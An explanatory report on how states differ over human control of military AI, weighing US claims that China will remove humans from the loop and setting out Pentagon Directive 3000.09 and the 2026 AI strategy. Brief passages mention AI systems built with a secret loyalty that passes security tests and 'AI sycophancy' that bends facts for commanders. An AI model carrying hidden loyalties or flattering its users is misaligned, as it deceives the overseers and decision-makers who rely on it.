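# How states differ on human control of military AI, and whether China plans to do without it

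## What a human in the loop is, and what is claimed about China

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, to plan attacks and, in some weapons, to carry them out. Governments disagree about how much of that work a person must do or approve. The best-known standard is the "human in the loop", a person who must approve before the machine can use force. Since 2015 American officials and officers have repeatedly said that authoritarian states, China among them, will do without that person while the United States will not. The *Defense Primer* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, reports that senior defense officials have said the United States may have to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

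### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe what a person can do about a particular attack. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot use force until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine, once activated, selects and attacks targets, and no person can intervene in time. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), an early argument for banning fully autonomous weapons, uses the same three categories, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines them in much the same way.

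The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses different terms. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human action. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that this includes weapons that an operator supervises. Under this definition, a weapon with a human on the loop is autonomous, so a general's promise that a person will always supervise does not rule out autonomous weapons. "In the loop" is also broader than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service applies the term to fire-and-forget missiles because a person chose the target, even though the missile uses automatic functions to reach it.

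Armed forces already use autonomous weapons in this sense against missiles, radars and warships, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC notes that they generally use these weapons where there are no civilians, and often under human supervision.

The value of that supervision depends on how much time the supervisor has. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favored such weapons but thought an override was useless if the operator merely rubber-stamped the weapon's decisions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and argues that on-the-loop oversight fails under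 realistic conditions because of short decision times and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

### The kill chain

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. In Brussels in April 2016, Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, listed the steps of the American counter-terrorism version as find, fix, finish, assess and disseminate. He said that machines could help with every one (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*).

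Suppose the target is a mobile missile launcher in a wood. Software scans drone video and flags a suspicious shape (find). A second sensor pinpoints its position and tracks it (fix). Someone then has to decide whether the shape is a launcher, whether civilians are nearby and which weapon to use, and give the order. The unit fires (finish). New images show whether the launcher was destroyed (assess), and the result goes to other units (disseminate). A person can be involved at any of these points. An analyst can check the flagged shape, a lawyer can study the surroundings, a commander can approve the shot, and an operator can call off a weapon in flight if it has a data link. Terms like "in the loop" mostly refer to the decision between fix and finish, so a force could automate everything before that decision and still have a human in the loop.

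A decision-support system is software that sorts data, proposes targets or drafts plans for a person who decides. The ICRC does not count it as an autonomous weapon when a human makes the decision. Yet much military AI is now decision-support software. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes these systems as fully integrated into current wars, used mainly for planning, targeting and evaluating attacks.

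The person who approves a strike at the end of such a chain sees the targets that the software proposed and may never see what it discarded. If that person has little time or no means of checking, approval becomes a formality. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that machine-learning systems are opaque, and that they substitute statistical inference for the human judgment that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. That distinction is harder to apply when an officer approves every proposal within three seconds.

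### Thirty drones in 100 seconds

The numbers in this example are invented. One operator controls a battery of interceptors that defends a base. Thirty attack drones arrive within 100 seconds. The operator needs 10 seconds to check each drone and approve a shot, and so can approve at most ten shots.

With a human in the loop, the battery fires at those ten. The other twenty get through, although the battery could have engaged them.

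With a human on the loop, the battery fires at all thirty unless the operator objects. The operator still has time to examine only ten, so the battery engages the other twenty unexamined. If one of the thirty is actually a friendly aircraft returning home, and the operator picks which ten to examine at random, the chance of checking that aircraft is one in three. The operator can also switch off the whole battery, but that would let the real drones in.

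With a human out of the loop, the battery again engages all thirty, and nobody can stop it from attacking the friendly aircraft. The last human decision came earlier, when someone switched the battery on and set where and when it may attack, and what kinds of object.

For the twenty drones that nobody examined, having a human on the loop is nearly the same as having one out of it. Supervision provides ten checks and the ability to switch the system off. A commander who insists on a human in the loop has some options. Three operators could approve all thirty shots between them. One operator could cut each check to a little over three seconds, but checks that short can lead to rubber-stamping. Or the operator could approve the thirty as a group. American policy might still class that as human in the loop, since its semi-autonomous category covers "specific target groups" that an operator has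 selected.

In a December 2016 talk, published as Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), Work said that Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defense system, had had an automatic option since 1986. In his example, sixty missiles come in at two or three times the speed of sound, and the crew turns on the automatic mode and trusts it. The crew is then on the loop if it has time to stop the system, and out of the loop if it doesn't.

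### Where the claim about China comes from

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. A series of purges had reduced the commission from seven members to two by August 2026, leaving only Xi and a career discipline inspector (Lim, 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). The PLA expects AI to change the character of war and calls the result "intelligentized warfare", which it sees as the stage after mechanized warfare and "informatized" warfare, the latter based on computer networks. Xi told the 2017 party congress to speed up military intelligentization, and a 2019 defense white paper described intelligentized warfare as approaching (Kania, 2020, *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*). The term covers command, intelligence analysis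 and many kinds of weapons, but does not specify what role humans will have in them.

The claim that China will leave the human out took shape in speeches by Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary. On December 14, 2015, at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank he had once led, he offered what he called a hypothesis: authoritarian regimes that regard people as the weak link will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" (Work 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*). As his main evidence, he said the USSR had conceived its reconnaissance-strike complex, a network to connect sensors with long-range weapons, as completely automated. For Russia, he quoted the chief of its general staff on a future robotic unit that could fight independently. About China, he observed only that it was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy, which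 he was urging the United States to do as well. He also cited Israel's Iron Dome, which automatically identifies incoming rockets that will land harmlessly and lets them fall, as an example of automation that would continue.

Work returned to the theme on March 30, 2016, at a *Washington Post* event. According to the newspaper's report, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *The killer robot threat*, he added a motive, which was that autonomous weapons would keep the power to act among a handful of leaders. According to the Pentagon's account of the same event, Pellerin (2016), in *Work*, he ruled out lethal authority for American machines except where things move faster than human reaction, as in cyber or electronic warfare. By December he was more cautious, and said in the talk at Brookings that authoritarian regimes "may gravitate" toward delegation. His argument still rested mainly on the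 Soviet example. One authoritarian state's plans in the 1980s are some reason to look closely at another, but they are weak evidence for a forecast about China, whatever the theoretical reasons why regimes might differ.

Work's own examples also made the contrast less clear. In the same talk he imagined a commander giving an autonomous weapon a ranked list of targets, such as an aircraft carrier, then a battleship, then a heavy cruiser, and telling it to find and hit one of them. Work called this human control because a person had set the priorities. But a weapon that picks its ship from such a list also looks very much like an autonomous weapon as the Pentagon defines one.

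Later versions of the claim rest on other evidence. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) used Chinese-language sources to report that some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human thought can no longer keep up with combat. She concluded that the PLA "could prove less adverse" to taking humans out of the loop, but added that it was probably also worried about controllability. Her evidence is much better than the Soviet analogy, and she draws a suitably careful conclusion from it.

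In November 2019 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy". This is evidence of how the drones were marketed for export. Kania suspected that Esper meant a product of the company Ziyan, and pointed out that it is hard to tell from a drone's appearance how autonomous it is. Since 2011 the PLA's official dictionary has defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. As of 2020, Kania knew of no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition.

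A 2024 US Army intelligence report gave another reason. According to the passage quoted in Osborn (2024), China's leaders worry about corruption in the lower ranks and want to remove the individual soldier from decisions as far as possible, in favor of "machine-driven guidance". The passage cites no Chinese source. Its claim also differs from Work's, because guidance is decision support, and a soldier who follows a computer's recommendation and pulls the trigger is still in the loop.

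By 2026 Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy commander of US Army Futures Command, was stating the hypothesis as fact. He told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were all aiming to replace humans with AI. His example was a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically, but he identified no Chinese program. In the same article Dean Korsak, another retired officer, pointed out that the United States has long used land mines, which cannot tell friend from foe either.

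None of this refutes the claim. Kania thought it very likely that the PLA's capabilities went well beyond what open sources show, and officers with access to secret intelligence may know more than they can cite. But the claim has come to be worded more firmly, and the public evidence for it has not become stronger. On the American side of the comparison, Osborn describes a firm Pentagon requirement for a human in the loop when force is lethal, but the Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit weapons that work without one.

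### Four questions inside the claim

The claim that China will "leave the human out" can refer to what China says officially, what its military theorists expect, what its systems require before they can fire, or what its forces would do in a war. These can differ, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

Official statements show what a government is willing to be quoted on. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, finds that China's position in UN talks is closer to human supervision "on the loop" than to human approval of each strike. China could keep to that position and still field a wide range of autonomous weapons.

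Theorists are freer to speculate, and those who predict that humans will fall behind may be giving a warning rather than describing a plan. Lim finds that *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, regularly insists that the final decision belongs to a human commander.

Whether a system needs human approval to fire depends on its design, and the useful evidence is specifications, tests, and the notices in which the PLA describes what it wants to buy. A drone that flies itself at an arms fair may still need an operator's approval to fire. Many systems will probably let operators turn this requirement on or off, as Aegis does, and then the design shows only which modes are possible.

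Conduct in war is the hardest to know in advance. An American or Chinese commander who has approved every shot in exercises may turn on the automatic mode when thirty drones are 100 seconds away. The nearest substitutes for direct evidence are the record of other armed forces in recent wars, surveys of officers, and simulations.

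## Why political systems and military traditions might lead to different choices

Robert Work hypothesized that authoritarian rulers regard people as the weak link and so will drift toward full automation. An argument based on command tradition implies almost the opposite for China, and one based on military competition implies that politics will hardly matter. There is little direct evidence about Chinese weapons, so it helps to know beforehand which observations would support each argument.

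### Rulers who distrust their soldiers

An army strong enough to beat a foreign enemy can also remove its own ruler. Political scientists call the usual precautions coup-proofing, all of which make the army worse at fighting. The ruler promotes officers for loyalty over skill, breaks up any rival center of power, and often keeps several armed forces to watch one another.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that machines can help rulers who fear their own armed forces. A fighter squadron puts pilots in the air with weapons they could turn against the regime. With robots, a small number of loyalists could run a larger force from command posts that the regime controls.

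Horowitz expects autocrats' distrust of people to lead them to favor machines, other things being equal, even though they like to keep force in their own hands and may at first dislike giving power to machines too. He thinks this preference is stronger in Leninist states such as China, which do not usually set rival armed forces against each other and so have no balance between them for automation to upset. He extends the reasoning to nuclear weapons, where a ruler may fear that crews will refuse an order to launch.

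The argument implies that fewer soldiers will stand between the ruler and the weapon, but not that China will take the human out of the loop. A trusted officer near Beijing could approve every shot, which would keep a human in the loop and still solve the ruler's problem fairly well. Perimeter, the Soviet system for automating nuclear retaliation, may also have kept humans in the loop. Accounts disagree on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service, but Horowitz reports that in most of them, a machine that detected an attack and got no answer from the General Staff would have passed launch authority to local commanders.

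The main objection is that loyalty is harder to secure in a machine than the argument assumes. A ruler who doubts a colonel can promote him, spy on him or imprison him. None of this works on software, and the people who write it may be disloyal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that the leaders of AI projects could build systems with a secret loyalty to themselves, including military robots that pass security tests. A ruler who replaces 10,000 soldiers with robots may then depend on the loyalty of a few dozen engineers instead. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could also happen in an established democracy, where a leader might be tempted by forces that never refuse an unlawful order.

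Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, finds this problem in Chinese military writing. The operator of an autonomous weapon at some point gives up control to the software, and Metcalf judges that current PLA doctrine does not accept this because the party demands absolute control of its army. He expected the PLA to use AI in the near term to improve what it already had, without fielding fully autonomous systems. But he also wrote that it would be surprising if the PLA held back once it believed it had solved the control problem, so the party's objection may last only while the machines are unreliable.

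A ruler also has reason to be wary of AI's advice. Liu Zhen of the *South China Morning Post* reported on a *PLA Daily* article that called "AI sycophancy" a severe threat to command decisions. The term refers to the tendency of AI models to bend facts to suit their users. A leader whose officers are already afraid to bring him bad news would get little use from AI that also agrees with him. Xi Jinping's purges suggest that he distrusts his officers, although analysts dispute whether AI could replace them.

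Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) argues that authoritarian regimes would want autonomous weapons mainly for use at home, as a cheap and reliable way of staying in power. If so, China's internal security forces would be a better test than its missile units of whether distrust leads rulers to adopt such weapons.

### Orders from the center

Western armies teach mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. Suppose a colonel orders a captain to stop the enemy from crossing a river before dawn, and the captain finds the bridge destroyed. Under mission command, the captain moves the company to a ford downstream without asking. In a centralized army, the captain would report the destroyed bridge and wait for new orders.

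*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer 2025), a short commentary, describes the PLA as firmly centralized. Its main source is the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University. The textbook accepts that operations need flexibility, but in Mayer's reading it presents AI as a way to make central decisions faster, without delegating more of them. Senior leaders could also use AI to monitor operations in detail. A strategy textbook is weak evidence of how Chinese captains behave in the field, but the general picture of a hierarchical army under party control is not controversial.

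The implications for machines are less obvious. On the simplest reading, an army that doesn't let captains improvise won't let drones improvise either. It will spend its money on decision support for headquarters and require high-level approval to fire. An army used to mission command already gives subordinates a purpose and accepts that they may act in unexpected ways. The weapon in Work's example, which has a ranked list of ships to hunt, has been given the same kind of order. By this reasoning, the United States would be readier than China to delegate to weapons, which is the opposite of Work's claim.

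But leaders who want central control could also see a machine as the perfect subordinate, because it never substitutes its own judgment for its orders. That would fit the preference for "machine-driven guidance" that the US Army report quoted by Osborn attributes to Chinese leaders. Much depends on whether party leaders think of an autonomous weapon as a junior officer with discretion or as an order that carries itself out. A cruise missile with fixed coordinates is plainly an order, but a drone swarm that picks its own targets is closer to a junior officer whose decisions are particularly hard to understand.

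Central control also needs working communications. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, points out that AI-driven command depends on secure and uninterrupted data. Jamming or a cyberattack could leave PLA commanders to decide without AI, and an enemy that does something unexpected could make the AI's recommendations useless. A force that has lost contact with headquarters must either stop or carry on alone. If its junior officers have had little practice at this, preset machines may look like the better option. In that case, a tradition of central control would make a military cautious about autonomy in peacetime but quick to turn to it in war.

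The American tradition may also change. The Pentagon's own plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, would connect sensors and commanders across all its forces. A general who can watch a platoon's video feed may well start commanding the platoon directly.

### People and weapons

The Chinese side of the philosophical argument usually begins with "On Protracted War", a 1938 essay in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. Japan had invaded the year before and was winning. Pessimists argued that China could only draw level if its military and economic power equaled Japan's, and that this was impossible. Mao called this the theory that "weapons decide everything" and rejected it as mechanical. Weapons were important, he wrote, but "it is people, not things, that are decisive", because people have to wield military and economic power. He argued that if most people in China, in Japan and abroad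 took China's side, China could become the stronger country despite its worse weapons. He also expected China's weapons to improve during the war.

Mao was arguing, on behalf of the weaker side, that morale and political support win wars. That argument does not require a person to approve each shot. A strict Maoist could accept a submarine that hunts on its own, provided that people had designed it, the party had sent it and the population supported the war.

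The idea is still current in the PLA, though not everyone draws the same conclusion from it. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, read the articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Some writers said that humans would always be the decisive factor in war. Others thought that AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders, and that one day only AI might be able to defeat AI. In 2021 the newspaper had printed both sides of the question on one page, in a debate between Liang and Hong that Metcalf translates. Liang predicted that unmanned systems would eventually do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. Hong answered that people always control the equipment, and that humans must hold the "right to fire" even if none of them are on the battlefield.

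Horowitz observes that democracies such as the United States, Britain and Israel regularly talk about the importance of their people. This does little to distinguish them from China, since the PLA has also talked about the importance of people since Mao.

Western critics of autonomous weapons usually focus on the individual killing. They object to machine error, but *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey study of nine countries, notes that they also think it wrong in itself to delegate lethal judgment to a machine. One reason is human dignity. If nobody weighs a person's life before a weapon takes it, that person has been treated as an object, however accurate the weapon is. Another reason is personal responsibility. Someone should answer for a wrongful death, but a machine cannot stand trial, and its programmer, manufacturer and the officer who switched it on can all blame each other.

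Unlike Mao's reason, both of these apply to each attack. If inherited ideas shape policy, Western states are likely to want an identifiable person to be responsible for every strike, while China is likely to care more about human command of the war as a whole and less about individual engagements.

This division is too neat, because the ideas have crossed borders. In 2020, Wu and Qiao worried in *PLA Daily* that responsibility for an intelligent weapon's mistakes would be spread across its designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors. In 2021, scientists at China's National University of Defense Technology wrote about the "responsibility gap" in lethal decisions, and every work they cited was foreign. According to Lim, *PLA Daily* usually defends human command by arguing that only a commander can bear the responsibility of war, which is close to the Western argument, at least in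 wording.

Chinese military researchers who repeat Western criticisms of military AI may not be making the same argument. Metcalf explains that they often summarize Western scholars to raise a concern without recommending a policy, which is the party's prerogative. He adds that the PLA treats military ethics as a political matter, in which right conduct follows from the party's guidance. A Chinese commander who "bears responsibility" may therefore be answerable mainly to the party, whereas a Western critic has in mind accountability to a court or the victim's family.

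Scholars call inherited beliefs about war a state's "strategic culture", and critics complain that the concept can explain any outcome. Mao's teaching that people decide wars can explain why the PLA keeps humans in the loop, and a collectivist tradition that gives little weight to individual judgment can explain why it removes them. American choices can likewise be attributed to either respect for individual conscience or enthusiasm for technology. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston made a version of this complaint in 1995, arguing that earlier writers had counted a state's behavior as part of its culture and so could not use the culture to explain the behavior. The argument from philosophy is useful only if it rules out some outcomes in advance. It would be evidence against the argument if China insisted on human approval of every strike while letting software plan whole campaigns.

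### Pressures that all armies share

According to the theory of military emulation, these differences should shrink. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, gave the best-known version of the theory in 1979. No world government protects states from each other, so each has to watch its rivals. When one finds a weapon or method that wins, the others copy it, because those that don't may lose the next war. In the decades before the First World War, Chile and Argentina modeled their armies on Germany's without adopting its politics. On this theory, a political system can affect how quickly and how well a state copies, but has much less effect on what it copies.

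*A Comparative Analysis of the United States and China's Experience ...* (Danilov, Danilova and Dubrovskiy, 2026), a Russian study of military AI, finds that the PLA uses American forces as its main benchmark and fears a "generation gap" between the two. According to the study, the two countries are developing roughly the same number of weapons that use advanced technology. The PLA has also copied American vocabulary, and its newspaper discusses autonomy in terms of humans in, on and out of the loop.

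States can also copy a rival because of false beliefs about it. If American officials believe that China is giving up human control of military AI, they have a reason to do the same, whether or not they are right. Chinese planners can reason the same way from American speeches.

Two technical pressures, speed and jamming, push states toward autonomous weapons even without a rival to copy. An operator facing thirty drones cannot check them all in time, whatever the government's views on human dignity, and jamming cuts the link between a remote weapon and the person controlling it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists both among the incentives for autonomy and cites commanders in Ukraine who want more of it. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz estimates that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

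But these are mostly cases where the machine has an obvious advantage, such as shooting down missiles, so agreement on them is weak evidence of agreement about attacks on people. Armies can also respond to the same pressure in different ways. For example, a drone controlled through a trailing optical fiber is immune to radio jamming, so a human can keep operating it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* cites Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory. A cautious government could see that risk as a reason to slow down.

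Militaries also need a success to emulate, and until one visibly wins by removing human control, its rivals have only forecasts that doing so would work. Buying a technology is also easier than working out how to use it. Horowitz argues that the states that win in periods of technological change are generally those that work out how to use a technology, more than those that focus on the technology itself. The PLA could have American-style drones and still use them differently from the US military.

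### What a state needs at the moment

The last argument is that manpower, threat and recent combat explain states' choices better than Mao's ideas or mission command do. A general who is short of soldiers will accept a machine that a general with plenty would send back for more testing, and a country under attack will take risks it would refuse in peacetime.

Horowitz argues that how threatened a nuclear state feels can affect its willingness to automate. States confident in their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, have little reason to risk automation, while vulnerable states such as North Korea or even Pakistan may find it more tempting. He suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers could come from its sense that its conventional forces are inferior to those of the United States.

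Russia is also authoritarian, though, so a Russian robot submarine is equally good evidence that regime type matters. Insecure democracies are a better test of whether regime type or insecurity matters more. If Ukraine, with an elected government and too few soldiers, delegates more to machines than China does, regime type is probably not the main cause. A secure autocracy that automated heavily in peacetime would suggest that regime type matters more.

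Recent combat matters because armies learn from it what their machines can do. Horowitz describes a cycle in which users first trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about the right amount. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War were stuck in the distrustful phase, preferring familiar muzzle-loading guns although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn also found that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to be overconfident in it.

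China last fought a major war in 1979. This inexperience could make the PLA reckless with autonomous weapons or too timid with them, and China's circumstances alone don't show which is more likely. Takagi cites Giulio Douhet, the Italian strategist of the 1920s who thought that bombing alone could win wars, as an example of how far theory can go beyond experience. But Takagi also found that Chinese military authors were well aware that AI can fail, escalate a crisis or escape control, and that their worries closely resembled American ones.

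Military need, like strategic culture, is also too easy to cite as an explanation after the fact. A government that is short of soldiers could buy robots, but it could also lower the conscription age, give up ground or buy more artillery shells. If it does buy robots, an analyst can always say afterward that it needed them. Needs also change quickly, so what the PLA does in peacetime may be a poor guide to what it would do in the third week of a war over Taiwan.

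Most of this theorizing concerns China and the United States, so the predictions for Russia, Israel and Ukraine are rougher extrapolations.

| Argument | China | United States | Russia | Israel | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime type | A few loyalists control many machines, whether or not they approve each shot | Little political reason to remove soldiers | Like China, but less so if the Kremlin balances other armed forces against the army | Like the United States | Like the United States |
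| Command tradition | AI serves headquarters; approval to fire stays high up; autonomy spreads mainly if communications fail | Junior commanders get more say over when to use autonomous modes | Like China | Like the United States | Mixed, with a centralized Soviet inheritance and more freedom in newer drone units |
| Philosophy | Firm on human command of the war, relaxed about single strikes | A named person answers for each strike | No clear prediction | Like the United States | Like the United States |
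| Convergence | Follows American systems closely and automates the same tasks | Automates where speed or jamming requires it, and cites China as a reason | Copies whatever works for Ukraine | Automates missile and rocket defense early | Copies whatever works for Russia |
| Circumstance | Uneven adoption in peacetime; possibly a fast change in war | Moderate pressure, given a secure nuclear deterrent and distant enemies | Strong pressure from war losses and conventional weakness | Strong pressure from a small population and frequent attacks | The strongest pressure of the five, and so the most delegation to machines |

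## What United States policy requires

The Department of Defense's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter issued the original, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as deputy defense secretary, and Kathleen Hicks approved a revised version in the same role in January 2023. Both versions require autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither requires a human in the loop.

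Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that work without one. American officials sometimes describe the directive as if it required one. In June 2026 an unnamed Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

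### What counts as appropriate judgment

The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of war and even the function within a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. An officer who considers what else might be flying nearby before switching on an interceptor battery can therefore meet the standard without approving any of the shots that follow.

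Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clear up this ambiguity. But the vagueness is useful in diplomacy. In an annotated copy of the new text, the think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase was the centerpiece of the American position at the United Nations, and that changing it would have been very significant.

Other parts of the directive are more definite. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show clearly what the machine will do and what the operator has to do. Anyone who authorizes or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

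The definitions also settle a case that Robert Work left unclear when he imagined a weapon hunting ships from a ranked list. The "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon must be a particular group, such as a certain flotilla, rather than a type of target, such as one model of tank. So a missile sent against four ships that an operator has identified is semi-autonomous, while a missile told to find any aircraft carrier is autonomous, even if it works from a ranked list.

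The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters most for current wars because it appears to exempt decision-support software such as Maven, the targeting system American forces used against Iran. Such software can propose a thousand targets without coming under the directive, as long as people order the strikes.

### The senior review

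Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, in addition to the ordinary process for buying weapons. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The armed service or agency that wants the weapon establishes whether it is autonomous. If it can only engage targets that an operator has selected, it needs no senior review. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous.
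2. The service checks whether an earlier approval covers the weapon. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the approved ones.
3. The service checks the exemptions. Two of them cover weapons that an operator supervises and that engage only materiel, meaning equipment: those defending bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, and those defending deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Another covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example a beam that stalls an engine.
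4. Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that test plans exist and that lawyers have made a preliminary review.
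5. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research, and the three officials review the weapon again. They now need evidence where plans were enough before. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Operators need training and a clear way to switch it off, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

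If the officials refuse, the service may not go ahead. A working group with members from the testing, legal, AI and other offices advises the officials.

The battery that faced thirty drones in 100 seconds would be exempt if an operator supervised it, because it defends a staffed base against a saturation attack and fires at equipment. Without supervision, it would need the review. An autonomous weapon designed to select people as targets would need the review even with supervision, because the exemptions cover only equipment targets. But the directive does not prevent the three officials from approving such a weapon.

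Any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver removes the requirement that senior people outside the service agree. As the directive is worded, it does not remove the general standard of human judgment, the testing requirements, or the legal review that each service must carry out.

The timing of the reviews leaves more room for unreviewed work than the waiver does. Formal development starts only after much of the early design work, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A unit could therefore experiment with an autonomous swarm for some time before needing approval to field it.

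The review seems to have gone unused for years. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense inferred that either no program had combined enough autonomy with lethal force, or some had received waivers. Michael Horowitz, whose former Pentagon office receives the requests for review, confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. He still thought the policy had established a commitment to human judgment. The policy may also have led program managers to keep a human in the loop to avoid the paperwork, though that effect would be hard to measure. After the revision, the Pentagon would say little about whether reviews were taking place, DefenseScoop (2023) reported.

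### The 2026 strategy and the order to rewrite the directive

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which set the goal of making the department an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgment over the use of force, and it does not order anyone to remove humans from decisions, but it changes the conditions under which officials apply the older rules.

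The strategy memo requires the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The 2023 directive also accepts some risk, since it aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". But the directive makes officials show that a weapon is reliable enough, whereas the strategy memo counts test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to eliminate.

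The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, and can "waive non-statutory requirements". The senior review is one such requirement, but Directive 3000.09 reserves its waiver for the deputy secretary. The memo does not settle whether the board can waive the review too, so lawyers could argue the point.

The strategy also calls for vendors' latest AI models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. That deadline is ambitious even for office software, and for a model inside a weapon it would be hard to reconcile with the directive, which requires new testing when the software changes and a new senior review when the algorithms differ substantially. One of the strategy's seven flagship projects, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".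 Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Such experiments fall outside the definition of fielding.

The department had 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Suppliers could then no longer forbid uses that the law allows.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, told its clients that the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The firm also noted an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

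A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) was mostly worried about American troops and bases. He argued that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied civilians, and that the host country might then expel American forces or close its airspace to them. Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 revision, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

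*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, approves of the memorandum's plan for regular revisions but argues that the next one will matter only if it updates the definition of an autonomous weapon. The paper says people still apply the definition mainly to the drone or missile, an approach that no longer fits modern war.

The 90 days ran out on September 3. No new version appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

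### The dispute with Anthropic

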